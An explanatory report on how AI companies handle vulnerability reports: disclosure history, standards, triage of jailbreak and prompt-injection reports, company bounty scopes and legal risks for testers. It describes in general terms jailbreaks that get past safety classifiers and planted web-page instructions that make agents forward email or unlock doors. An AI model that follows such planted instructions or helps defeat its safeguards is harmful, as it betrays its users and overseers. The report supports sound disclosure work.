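# How AI companies receive and handle vulnerability reports

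## How software makers came to handle vulnerability reports, and why AI reports differ

A vulnerability usually means a weakness in a product that someone could use to cause harm or break the product's security. A vulnerability report is a message from someone outside the company telling it about such a weakness. Software makers have handled these reports since the late 1980s. Many now publish a disclosure policy, which explains how to send a report and what to expect in return, and some run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports.

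AI companies inherited these arrangements. Their products include large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and answer questions in ordinary language, and agents, which use such a model to act for a person, for example by reading mail or running code. Outsiders find faults in these products too. They talk a chatbot past its safeguards, open an account and see a stranger's conversation, or get an agent to obey instructions planted on a web page. Some of these faults fit the old procedure well and others fit it badly, for reasons that depend on how the procedure works.

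### One report, from receipt to credit

An invented but ordinary example is a photo-storage website that puts each album's number in the web address. A customer changes one digit and sees a stranger's holiday pictures, because the server checked that the customer had logged in but not who owned the album.

From here the case should go through the stages in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States that mediates between the people who find vulnerabilities and the companies that must fix them. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published detailed official advice on running these stages, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security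 Researchers*. CISA wrote the guide with the US National Security Agency and agencies of Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

**Receipt.** The customer needs an address to send the report to. CISA and its partners want companies to keep that address separate from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook a report, underrate it or leak it by accident. An ideal report contains a write-up of the weakness, an assessment of its impact and a "minimized proof of concept", the smallest demonstration that the weakness exists. For the album, two web addresses and one screenshot would be enough. A good policy limits testers to the least intrusion that confirms the weakness, so the customer should not download a thousand albums to make the case more vivid.

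**Acknowledgement** is the company's reply that it has received the report. CISA suggests replying within a set time, such as two to three business days. The reply doesn't commit the company to a view on whether the report is correct, but it confirms that a person has the message, which matters to a finder deciding whether to wait or go elsewhere.

**Triage** is the first sorting, when staff decide whether the report is real, how severe the weakness is, and who must fix it. Staff at the photo company create two test accounts, change the digit and see the wrong album. One test is enough because the result would be the same every time. CISA recommends judging severity with a structured method such as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which helps staff decide which reports to deal with first. When they judge the risk, staff should not assume that customers have switched on every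 protection the manual recommends.

**Fix.** A developer adds the missing ownership check, which may take only a few lines of code. The company then shares the repair with the customer, who tries the trick again and confirms that it fails. The company should also check every other page that takes a number from the address bar for the same mistake.

An **advisory** is the public notice of a vulnerability and its remedy. It normally lists the affected products and versions, the root cause, the severity, what customers should do, and a CVE identifier, which is a number from an international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The photo company can repair its own servers, so its customers need do nothing. But a company whose product runs on customers' machines depends on them to install the update, and they may never install it if they do not hear about it. CISA therefore advises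 against the "silent fix", where a maker repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it in the release notes.

**Credit.** The advisory names the finder, if the finder agrees. Where a company pays no bounty, this is all the finder gets.

The embargo is the limited period between the report and the advisory, when the finder and everyone else who knows about the vulnerability keep it private. In the overall process, called coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the maker privately, and the two agree when to tell the public. Most policies also include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, though its wording varies widely.

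### Why there is a date for publication

The Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in November 1988, led to the creation of CERT/CC that same year. CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities ever since, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. A coordinator takes a finder's report, passes it to every maker whose product has the weakness, and manages the embargo. CERT/CC now does some of this for AI products as well.

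Over the following decade two camps formed. Some researchers held that a finder should publish at once and in full, so that users could protect themselves and makers who had ignored private letters would have to act. But attackers read the same mailing lists, and on the day of publication no patch exists. Makers tended to prefer silence, but an attacker may find the same weakness independently, and secrecy then protects only the maker's reputation. A maker that faces no publicity also has little reason to spend money on a repair, because most of the harm from an attack falls on its customers.

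Coordinated disclosure was a compromise between software makers and the people who find vulnerabilities. The maker gets time to fix the flaw before it is made public, and the finder is assured that this time will end. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act, because delay does it almost no harm while the flaw is secret. If the flaw is still unfixed when the deadline passes, customers learn that their supplier left them exposed, and attackers learn where to look.

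*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, an economic analysis, treats the length of the maker's head start as a problem for a social planner, who sets a protected period knowing that the maker will respond to it. The length of the period influences both how soon the patch arrives and how good it is. A shorter period is not always better, because a hurried maker may ship a bad patch, or may miss the date and leave customers with a published weakness and no patch. CISA also advises caution about long embargoes, because malicious actors may discover the weakness for themselves and a secret shared among many parties tends to leak.

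Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether publicity makes software makers release patches sooner. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information service, and measured how long makers took to release patches and how disclosure changed that time. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a maker that has not yet released its patch will do so in the next short interval. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times.

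If, hypothetically, a maker had a constant 2% chance of releasing a pending patch on any given day, half of all patches would be out after about five weeks. With a 5% daily chance, half would be out after about two weeks. Both figures come from the formula for the median wait under a constant hazard *h*, which is ln 2 / *h*.

Arora and colleagues also found that makers responded faster to more severe vulnerabilities, that open-source makers responded faster than closed-source ones, and that makers responded more slowly when the disclosure did not come from CERT. The last result suggests that who publishes matters, and perhaps that makers take a threat to publish more seriously when an established body makes it.

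The result supports deadlines, with some reservations. Vulnerabilities were not randomly assigned to be published or kept secret, and those that became public early may have differed from the rest in ways that also affect patching. The study also measures what happens after a vulnerability becomes public, whereas a deadline is meant to make software makers act before then. It is reasonable to infer that a maker that would hurry after publication has reason to finish before it, but the study does not measure this directly. The evidence is also old. Shape of Code (2016), a blog that revisited the study's data, dates it to 2001 to 2003, when the typical product was a program on the customer's own computer and the typical repair was a change to its code.

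### What the standards ask of a company

By the 2010s, the practice was settled enough for international standards. Two voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover different parts of the work.

ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), which practitioners cite by its number, 29147, covers how a company receives vulnerability reports from outside and publishes remedies. The British edition, published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), requires a disclosure policy to include only a preferred way to contact the company. The recommended elements include the policy's scope, what a report should contain, secure means of communication, what the finder can expect to hear from the company, and recognition for finders. Legal considerations and a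 disclosure timeline are optional, so a company can follow the standard without promising finders protection from lawsuits or a disclosure date.

The companion standard, 30111, covers what happens inside the company. BSI's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019) sets out a sequence of preparation, receipt, verification, remedy development, release and post-release work. It requires leadership to commit to the process and a product security team to have a mission and capable staff, and it has separate provisions for the product division, for customer support and public relations, and for legal advice. The two standards connect when a report comes in and when information about the remedy goes out.

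ISO confirmed its 29147 standard in 2024 and now lists it as due for revision. It gave 30111 the same status on 26 September 2025. These standards are voluntary, but some governments now require some organizations to have a vulnerability disclosure policy. CISA points to a directive that binds US federal civilian agencies and to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which binds suppliers that operate in the EU.

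The third instrument, a small text file called security.txt, is much simpler. It is meant to help finders who want to report something but often can't work out whom to tell, and give up. Foudil and Shafranovich defined the file in *RFC 9116*, a specification from the internet's main technical standards body. A company places it at a fixed location on its website, where people and programs can find it. Only two fields are required. "Contact" gives an email address, telephone number or web form, and a company with several lists them in order of preference. "Expires" gives the date after which nobody should rely on the file, ideally less than a year ahead. The file can also link to the company's disclosure policy and to a page that thanks past finders.

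An attacker who has broken into a website can change the contact line in the file and collect the incoming reports. Foudil and Shafranovich therefore recommend that companies sign the file digitally and check it regularly for tampering.

The file from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how little such a file needs. It links to a submission form on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for many companies, gives an expiry date of 31 December 2026, and links to a disclosure policy. That is enough for a finder reporting a leaked password or a faulty web page, but one reporting a prompt that makes the model misbehave still has to check the policy to learn whether the company wants such reports through that form.

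### What changes when the product is an AI model

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail, so that it answers a request it should refuse. Most jailbreaks work for only one question or subject, but a universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. To guard against jailbreaks, makers often add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. A jailbreak of a product with a classifier has to get past both the classifier and the model's own safeguards.

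The user is the attacker in these cases but the victim in a prompt injection, where instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, make it act against the user's wishes. This can happen because a language model takes in its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. The result may be a misleading summary from a chatbot, or theft if the system is an agent with access to someone's files and accounts.

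*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two views on whether AI faults need their own rules. One is that AI faults are special, because a traditional program follows instructions that a person wrote, whereas a model follows probabilistic rules learned from data. The other is that only the outcome matters. If a command causes a system to leak confidential data, that is a vulnerability, whether the command exploited a database or a language model.

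There are good reasons for the second view, and the existing standard leaves room for it. The introduction to 29147 defines a vulnerability as behaviour or conditions that violate a security policy, explicit or implicit, and adds that vulnerabilities often come from a failure to handle untrusted input safely. Prompt injection fits that description almost perfectly. A jailbreak fits it less well, because when a chatbot explains something dangerous to the person who asked, nobody has lost any data and no server has gone down. For this reason, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI faults, uses the wider term "flaw". It defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of the system, whether or not an attacker is involved or harm has already occurred. It reserves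 "incident" for a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy.

Even if AI faults are vulnerabilities like any other, companies have to handle reports of them differently in four practical ways.

**A jailbreak report contains a working attack.** In the album case, the company can describe the weakness ("the server did not check ownership") without giving anyone a tool, and for many software vulnerabilities, turning a description into an attack takes real skill. The prompt in a jailbreak report can be pasted into a chat window and used without expertise, so the attack is available to everyone who opens the report, from the first reader at an outside bounty platform to the engineer who retests it. The advisory published at the end of the process should describe the vulnerability fully and accurately, but if the maker has only partly fixed the jailbreak, that description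 could serve as instructions. It may also expose other companies' users, since, as Longpre and colleagues point out, some flaws affect many developers' systems at once.

**Reproduction takes many tries.** A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal one time and a full answer the next. If a jailbreak succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, a staff member who tries the prompt five times will see no success about 77% of the time, and may close a valid report. They would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the jailbreak succeed at least once, and an attacker can make that many tries too. The success rate is therefore part of the finding, and the triage team needs the report to include the number of attempts.

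Staff must also know which system to test. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it and the reporter's location, since local law may affect the case. "Claude", for example, covers several model families and versions, with different modes of operation, which people use through a website, an API or another company's product. A prompt that fails on one of these may work on another. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

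**A fix is seldom complete.** A language model has no line of code for "explains dangerous things when asked in this manner" that its maker could correct. The maker can train the model further, but this takes time and may disturb behaviour that was fine before. Often it retrains the safety classifier instead, using the reported prompt and variations on it as examples of what to block. The classifier will then catch similar prompts, but a sufficiently different wording may still get through. The maker can set the classifier to block more readily, but then it also blocks more harmless questions. Piao and colleagues list whether models can be "patched" at all as one of the field's open questions. In practice, the maker lowers an attack's success rate, and someone has to decide what rate is low enough to close the case.

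That decision complicates the rest of the procedure. The person who found the album flaw could confirm the repair with one click, but someone who retries a jailbreak twenty times and fails learns only that the attack now works less often or needs rewording. Publication dates are also harder to justify, because the usual agreement assumes that the repair can be ready by a set date. The pressure that Arora and colleagues measured would presumably still affect an AI company, but it might lead the company to rush out a classifier that blocks little beyond the reported wording.

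**The evidence may itself be dangerous, private or illegal.** Ordinary software reports sometimes contain other people's data, and the standard advice is to keep the demonstration small. With AI products, the finder often cannot make the demonstration harmless. The proof that a jailbreak works is the answer it extracted, and a convincing answer about a biological weapon is too dangerous to email. Proving that a chatbot leaks conversations means showing a stranger's conversation. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025, and the child-safety specialists among them warned that a report could accidentally distribute illegal material, above all sexual images of children. Such material can fall under strict liability, which applies regardless of intent. A finder who attaches evidence, as reporters are normally told to do, may therefore commit an offence,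 and so may an employee who forwards the attachment to a colleague for a second opinion.

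## Which faults AI companies accept: 2018 to 2026

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by declining the reports. Tripadvisor did so in December 2018, when it excluded attacks on its AI systems from its bug bounty. Piao and colleagues found no earlier rule about AI when they traced companies' disclosure policies through web archives. By 2026, all the large model makers accepted reports of some AI faults. They agreed that a leak of one customer's data to another belongs in a bug bounty, and mostly agreed that a false answer does not. They disagreed about jailbreaks with many outside researchers and, to some extent, with each other.

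### What 264 companies accept and refuse

Piao and colleagues wanted to sample companies that build AI products, since many others only use the term in their marketing. They took product lists in nine categories from Gartner, a market research firm, and merged the entries so that each company appeared once. This gave them 264 companies, including model providers and makers of code assistants and data science platforms. They excluded companies that had only put a chatbot on their website.

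For each company, the researchers looked for a policy in security.txt files, on the main bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the company's own site. They found documents for 168 companies. The other 96, or 36%, had no channel for security reports, not even an email address. About 40% of the sample ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and 21 companies gave only a contact. Data science and machine learning platforms most often lacked a channel, at 68%, compared with 8% of model providers.

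Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI faults. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages to check that their labels were consistent. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what is expected by chance, was 0.816, indicating strong agreement. One researcher then labelled the rest.

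They also counted how often companies accept or refuse a fault by name. These are the counts for the faults that matter most here:

| Fault named in a policy | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond the user's authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying or stealing a company's model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
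| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Across all types of fault, there are 94 acceptances and 46 refusals. Harmful output, jailbreaking and hallucination account for 26 of the refusals. The counts are safer to use than the percentages, which are inconsistent within the study. Piao and colleagues report acceptance rates of both 45% and 42% for harmful output and both 17% and 14% for hallucination, while the counts give 45% and 14% respectively. The counts are small, however, and the 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaking is based on only 11 companies, so it would change by nine points if one of them changed its position.

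Companies most readily accept faults defined by the security rule they break, such as who may read which data. They are warier of faults defined by a technique, such as jailbreaking, or by a bad answer. Piao and colleagues suggest that the public's expectations may be what is new. People expect a chatbot's maker to prevent some kinds of misuse, but they don't expect a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter.

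Most of the sample had taken no position on AI faults. Piao and colleagues classed 115 companies as silent because they had a way to report vulnerabilities but had not updated it for AI. Only 46 had clarified how to report AI faults. Nine of those, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, offered detailed rules or support for testers, and 29 added AI products or attack types to existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, excluded AI faults from their bounties but offered another way to report them. Seven companies in the whole sample refused AI reports outright, though one of them, the bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary.

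The researchers compared archived copies of the policies and the change logs on bounty platforms, and found 205 changes concerning AI at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. After Tripadvisor's exclusion, Asana, which makes work management software, agreed in 2020 to consider prompt injection. Piao and colleagues date that change to June in one passage and to March in another. Both months are surprisingly early, because the researchers say prompt injection became a common topic only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Changes remained rare until 2023, when seven companies revised their policies. At least 20 did so in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Additions to what a company accepts made up 38% of the changes, and exclusions 19%.

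Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with reported incidents and published research. They took 320 incidents involving the sampled companies from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%, yet only 5% of companies accepted reports of such content. The research came from papers at four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 (260 papers according to the abstract, 359 according to the methods section). More than half dealt with technical attacks such as poisoning and model extraction, which are also the faults that companies accept most readily. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016. Google and Microsoft were the first companies to say they would accept reports of such attacks, in 2023.

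The mismatch with incidents is probably real but smaller than it looks. Journalists notice a chatbot that insults people but may never hear of a data leak that a company fixes quietly, and security conferences favour technical work. A company may also have accepted such reports throughout the seven-year gap under general terms written before anyone had AI in mind, so the gap doesn't prove neglect.

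### How companies treat the reports they get

A policy describes the faults a company is willing to consider, but a study of policy texts cannot show whether anyone reads a report, agrees with it and fixes the fault. Piao and colleagues found that Cursor, an AI code editor whose policy did not mention AI, had nevertheless patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code.

Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a report whose route and outcome a finder could not have predicted from either GitHub's or Microsoft's policies. Tenable, a security company, asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025 and again six days later. GitHub replied that reports had to come through HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. On 6 August Tenable noticed that the product had become open source and that its security file directed reports to Microsoft, GitHub's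 owner. Microsoft opened a case the same day, four weeks after Tenable's first message. Microsoft eventually decided that the problem was not a security issue because an existing protection, Workspace Trust, should deal with it.

Brown and Jaycox (2024) reported in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year. About one in six led a product team to act, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. Google paid just over $50,000, or about $360 for each report received. At an invitation-only AI hacking event that Google held in Tokyo in April 2025, some 70 reports earned over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 each, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Invited experts working for a few days on chosen targets are hardly comparable with the general public, but a table of accepted faults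 would look the same for both.

The widest gap between promise and practice comes from one finder's account. In *Trust & Safety*, xAI (the maker of the Grok models, now operating as SpaceXAI) tells people who find safety issues, "We take every report seriously." In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, sent the company's safety mailbox a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response, he and Adam Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Staff may have acted on the report without telling him.

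### Why companies refuse jailbreak reports

Piao and colleagues collected companies' reasons for excluding AI faults of any kind. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk and two said they could not patch the fault. Brown and Jaycox, a security engineer and a policy lawyer at Google, wrote the fullest defence of refusing jailbreak reports in particular. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote the most detailed reply. Both search for jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, so they know the reporting channels well and have a stake in improving them.

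Google's first reason is that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. Similarly, the December 2024 rules of Microsoft's AI bounty exclude prompt injection if only the attacker sees the result, and xAI excludes "self-exploitation". Ordinary security bounties also rarely cover attacks that people can carry out only on their own accounts. This reasoning is right for most jailbreaks, because nobody else is worse off if, for example, someone gets a chatbot to swear.

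But that argument holds only if the victim has to be a user of the product. A jailbroken model could help someone attack a hospital's computers and harm patients who have never used it. Microsoft (2024) used a better test in its guidance on jailbreaks, basing severity on the guardrail that the jailbreak gets past. Google's first criteria for AI reports (2023) included another useful test, excluding answers to harmful questions when the same answer was already available online. A company that used both tests could reject reports of a swearing chatbot and still accept a jailbreak that yields dangerous help that is hard to find elsewhere. Applying the tests would take more expertise, though. A bounty's triage staff can recognise a leaked password, but they would need a chemist to judge how much a paragraph of chemistry adds to what is in textbooks.

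A stronger argument for the companies is that model safety issues are not, as OpenAI put it in its 2024 bounty rules, "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Brown and Jaycox add that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks. They also point to a problem with paying bounties. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but nobody has a clear rule for deciding whether two differently worded prompts are the same bug. A company that paid for every new wording could keep paying for years and gain little.

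Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the claim that repairs need long-term effort, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They are right that a report can lead to quick improvement, though the fix would still be partial. A better reply is that companies already accept reports of faults they cannot fully repair. Google and OpenAI both pay for reports of prompt injection when it does damage, although it has no complete fix either. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaks in that the victim is the company's own customer and engineers can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do.

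There are also workable ways to pay for jailbreak reports. 0DIN, a bounty programme that takes reports about many companies' models, accepts jailbreaks but excludes some subjects, such as illicit drugs, for certain models. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $15,000 for faults in models and apps. 0DIN cannot repair another company's model, so it shows only that a buyer can sort and price jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI also pay for them, in separate and more restricted programmes that concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which are rarer and matter more. Even Google considered the question open. Brown and Jaycox acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm and said that Google planned to fund selected researchers to study how to classify them and spot duplicates.

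Seven companies in the study excluded AI faults on the grounds that the model was behaving as expected. Skyscanner, a travel search company, described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". This is fair where the maker has promised no protection. OpenAI, for instance, lets ChatGPT run code inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and does not want reports of this. Anthropic takes a similar position on a mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, that lets the agent change files in the working folder without asking. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible if other software on the machine then runs such a file.

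The argument is weak for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak by definition defeats a safeguard that the company chose to install. A company that expects some attacks to succeed has a reason to plan for reports of them. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google remarks that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", which Piao and colleagues used as their title. Google uses the remark to explain why it invites reports of such risks, although it can sound like the same excuse. It argues that a feature open to abuse should usually stay but needs protections against large-scale misuse.

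Reproducing reported faults is a burden for triage staff. Brown and Jaycox describe cases where staff could not reproduce a fault even with a well-written report and a clear screen recording. To address this, OpenAI requires in a programme it opened in March 2026 that an attack that hijacks someone's agent work at least 50% of the time.

A threshold saves staff time but is a poor measure of danger. A planted instruction that succeeds against one agent in ten will hijack about 1,000 agents if 10,000 read the page. Whether an attack meets the threshold also depends on how many attempts the staff make, and OpenAI's announcement gives no number. With ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 50% will fall short of five successes about 38% of the time. A threshold would be even harder to justify for jailbreaks, which an attacker can retry at will. The company would learn more by weighing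 the reported success rate against the harm.

Google prefers to collect complaints about content inside the product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explained that in-product feedback records details such as the model version and the user's context, which safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This addresses the reproduction problem, but when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", no acknowledgement, and no place to explain a method rather than a single bad answer. A separate form for legal complaints carried a warning that Google might take no action. These tools are poorly suited to delivering a serious report, though they may work well for gathering thousands of small complaints.

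A company can get both good metadata and a proper report. In its bounty rules, Microsoft asks the finder to type a short command in the chat, which returns a conversation ID, and to include that ID in the report. Google could ask people who report jailbreaks to do the same.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that a developer may prefer not to have a written record that it knew of a danger, because the record might later help an injured person prove negligence in court. No company would give this motive publicly. Legal scholars have raised the same concern, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no example of a company that ignored a report because of it. They add that when finders have nowhere to report a jailbreak, some publish it and others may sell it. By their account, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder has a reason to turn to the black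 market.

On balance, the companies have good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak and to keep most jailbreaks out of a queue meant for software bugs. Their reasons are much weaker for leaving someone who finds a serious jailbreak with no monitored address to write to, no reply and no way to describe the method.

### The scope rules in 2026

Google and Microsoft decide which faults to accept mainly by who is harmed. Google moved its AI rewards into a dedicated programme in October 2025. The programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, steal a model's parameters or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The top base reward, $20,000, is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as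 the Gemini apps. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* later put Google's total AI-related rewards at $890,000.

SecurityWeek lists prompt injection as out of scope for the programme, along with jailbreaks, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two injections that qualify, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The two accounts can both be right if the programme judges an injection by its result, so that changing only what the model writes is a content problem and opening a door is a security problem. The exclusion of jailbreaks already appears in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison from July of that year.

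As of December 2024, Microsoft's AI bounty offered $4,000 to $30,000 for serious vulnerabilities in Copilot, its AI assistant, and paid nothing for inaccurate or offensive answers. Offensive answers had a separate reporting page. Under its severity guide for AI systems, Microsoft likewise grades an attack that manipulates a model's responses by the attack's security impact and assesses content separately.

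OpenAI has gone furthest in opening a public programme for faults that are not conventional vulnerabilities. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March, runs alongside the older Security Bug Bounty, and staff can move reports between the two. The new programme accepts reports of hijacked agents, agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful agent actions if the finder can show plausible and material harm. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to get around account restrictions. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that there must be clear steps that would address the fault, and that researchers may use only their own test accounts as victims.

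Jailbreaks remain outside the programme, but the boundary is not entirely clear. OpenAI's examples are trivial: a model that uses rude language or returns information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI will also consider unlisted flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak that yields dangerous material might meet the first condition but not the second, for the reason OpenAI gave in 2024. OpenAI runs private campaigns for some such cases, including one on biology.

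Anthropic treats software faults and model faults separately. Its public bounty, in the version of 7 May 2026, covers infrastructure and code and excludes "jailbreaks, harmful content generation, and hallucinations". People can report safety issues and jailbreaks to a separate address, with enough detail for staff to replicate the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go slightly too far when they write that someone outside the bounties has nowhere to take a jailbreak involving weapons. However, the policy sets out no reward for reports sent to that address and no separate procedure for handling them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* does pay for universal jailbreaks, and in 2026 the company also opened an unpaid channel for jailbreaks that produce help with cyberattacks. Because Anthropic has several programmes, the single label that Piao and colleagues gave each company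 doesn't capture its position very well.

Meta asks for reports that show privacy or security issues in its language models, such as a way to extract training data. It closes reports of general software bugs that create no such risk. Until June 2026, xAI's security.txt file directed reports about product security to HackerOne and reports about "prompt injection, jailbreaking, etc" to the safety mailbox. This was unusual, because other companies treat prompt injection as a security matter once it harms a customer.

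### Where a finder would send four common faults

Suppose that a finder has four reports to make. In the first, a stranger's conversation appears in the finder's account. In another, hidden text on a web page makes an agent forward its user's email. The remaining two are a universal jailbreak and a chatbot that confidently gives a false answer. Under the rules above, they would go to these places:

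| Company | Stranger's conversation | Hijacked agent | Universal jailbreak | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Bug bounty | AI bounty | In-product feedback | In-product feedback |
| OpenAI | Security Bug Bounty | Safety Bug Bounty, if it works at least half the time | Private campaigns, for some subjects | Model-behaviour form (2024 rules) |
| Anthropic | Public bounty | Public bounty, if the fault lies in the software | Model safety address or a separate programme | No clear route |
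| Microsoft | Bug bounty | AI bounty, if it affects someone other than the attacker | No bounty if only the attacker sees the result | No bounty |
| Meta | Bug bounty | Bug bounty, if it creates a privacy or security risk | Outside the bounty | Outside the bounty |
| xAI | Bug bounty | Safety mailbox | Safety mailbox | Safety mailbox |

A report that a user can see a stranger's conversation is easy to accept as a fault because it resembles a report of a photo album that anyone can open by guessing its number. No company treats the use of a language model as an excuse for showing one customer's data to another.

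Reports of hijacked agents can be harder to classify than the table suggests. Anthropic's public policy does not mention prompt injection. A bypass of Claude Code's permission prompt is clearly a software flaw, and Anthropic still welcomed such reports in May 2026, though it warned that it would probably close many as duplicates while it worked on a broader fix. A report showing only that the model followed instructions on a web page might instead count as an issue with the model's responses. At xAI, someone whose injection steals email could reasonably report it to either the safety mailbox or the bounty program, which pays according to security impact. Finders in this position do best to describe the stolen email first and the technique second, because the companies' rules depend mostly on results.

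Almost every company takes reports of universal jailbreaks through a different kind of channel, and the finder may receive anything from a large reward to an automated reply. Someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models would have to learn each company's rules.

False answers usually involve no attacker and have no single fix, so it is sensible to exclude them from bounties, even though misinformation made up 15% of the incidents in Piao and colleagues' sample. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong bank account number, that is an ordinary model error when the chatbot made the number up, but a reportable prompt injection when a fraudster planted it in a web page. Microsoft's exclusion covers only content that the attacker alone sees, so a planted number that misleads somebody else could still qualify.

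## Legal protection for good-faith testers: 2022 to 2026

The large AI companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, so someone who reports a jailbreak is usually admitting that they broke the terms. Before sending the report, a careful tester will want to know what the company could do in response and who decides whether the testing was in good faith.

### What a tester risks

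Most of the argument has been about American law, which governs many of the leading developers. The main computer-misuse statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. The customer who changed a digit in a web address and saw a stranger's album is a typical hard case, because they had a valid account but no right to other people's pictures.

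Copyright law is a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technical measures, such as the encryption on a film disc, that control access to copyrighted works. Those works can include software. Violators can be sued, and they can face criminal liability if they act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, and the company could sue over it, but closing the account is quicker and needs no court. Losing an account hurts an AI tester more than someone who tests websites, because most leading models run on the developer's servers and answer only people with accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research,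 but leaves out most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In one public case, the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees.

### What the 2022 protections cover

On 19 May 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to make that type of product or its users safer. Looking for vulnerabilities in order to extort money from a product's owner does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime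 section before charging anyone under the Act. If the section advises against a charge, prosecutors must tell the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead.

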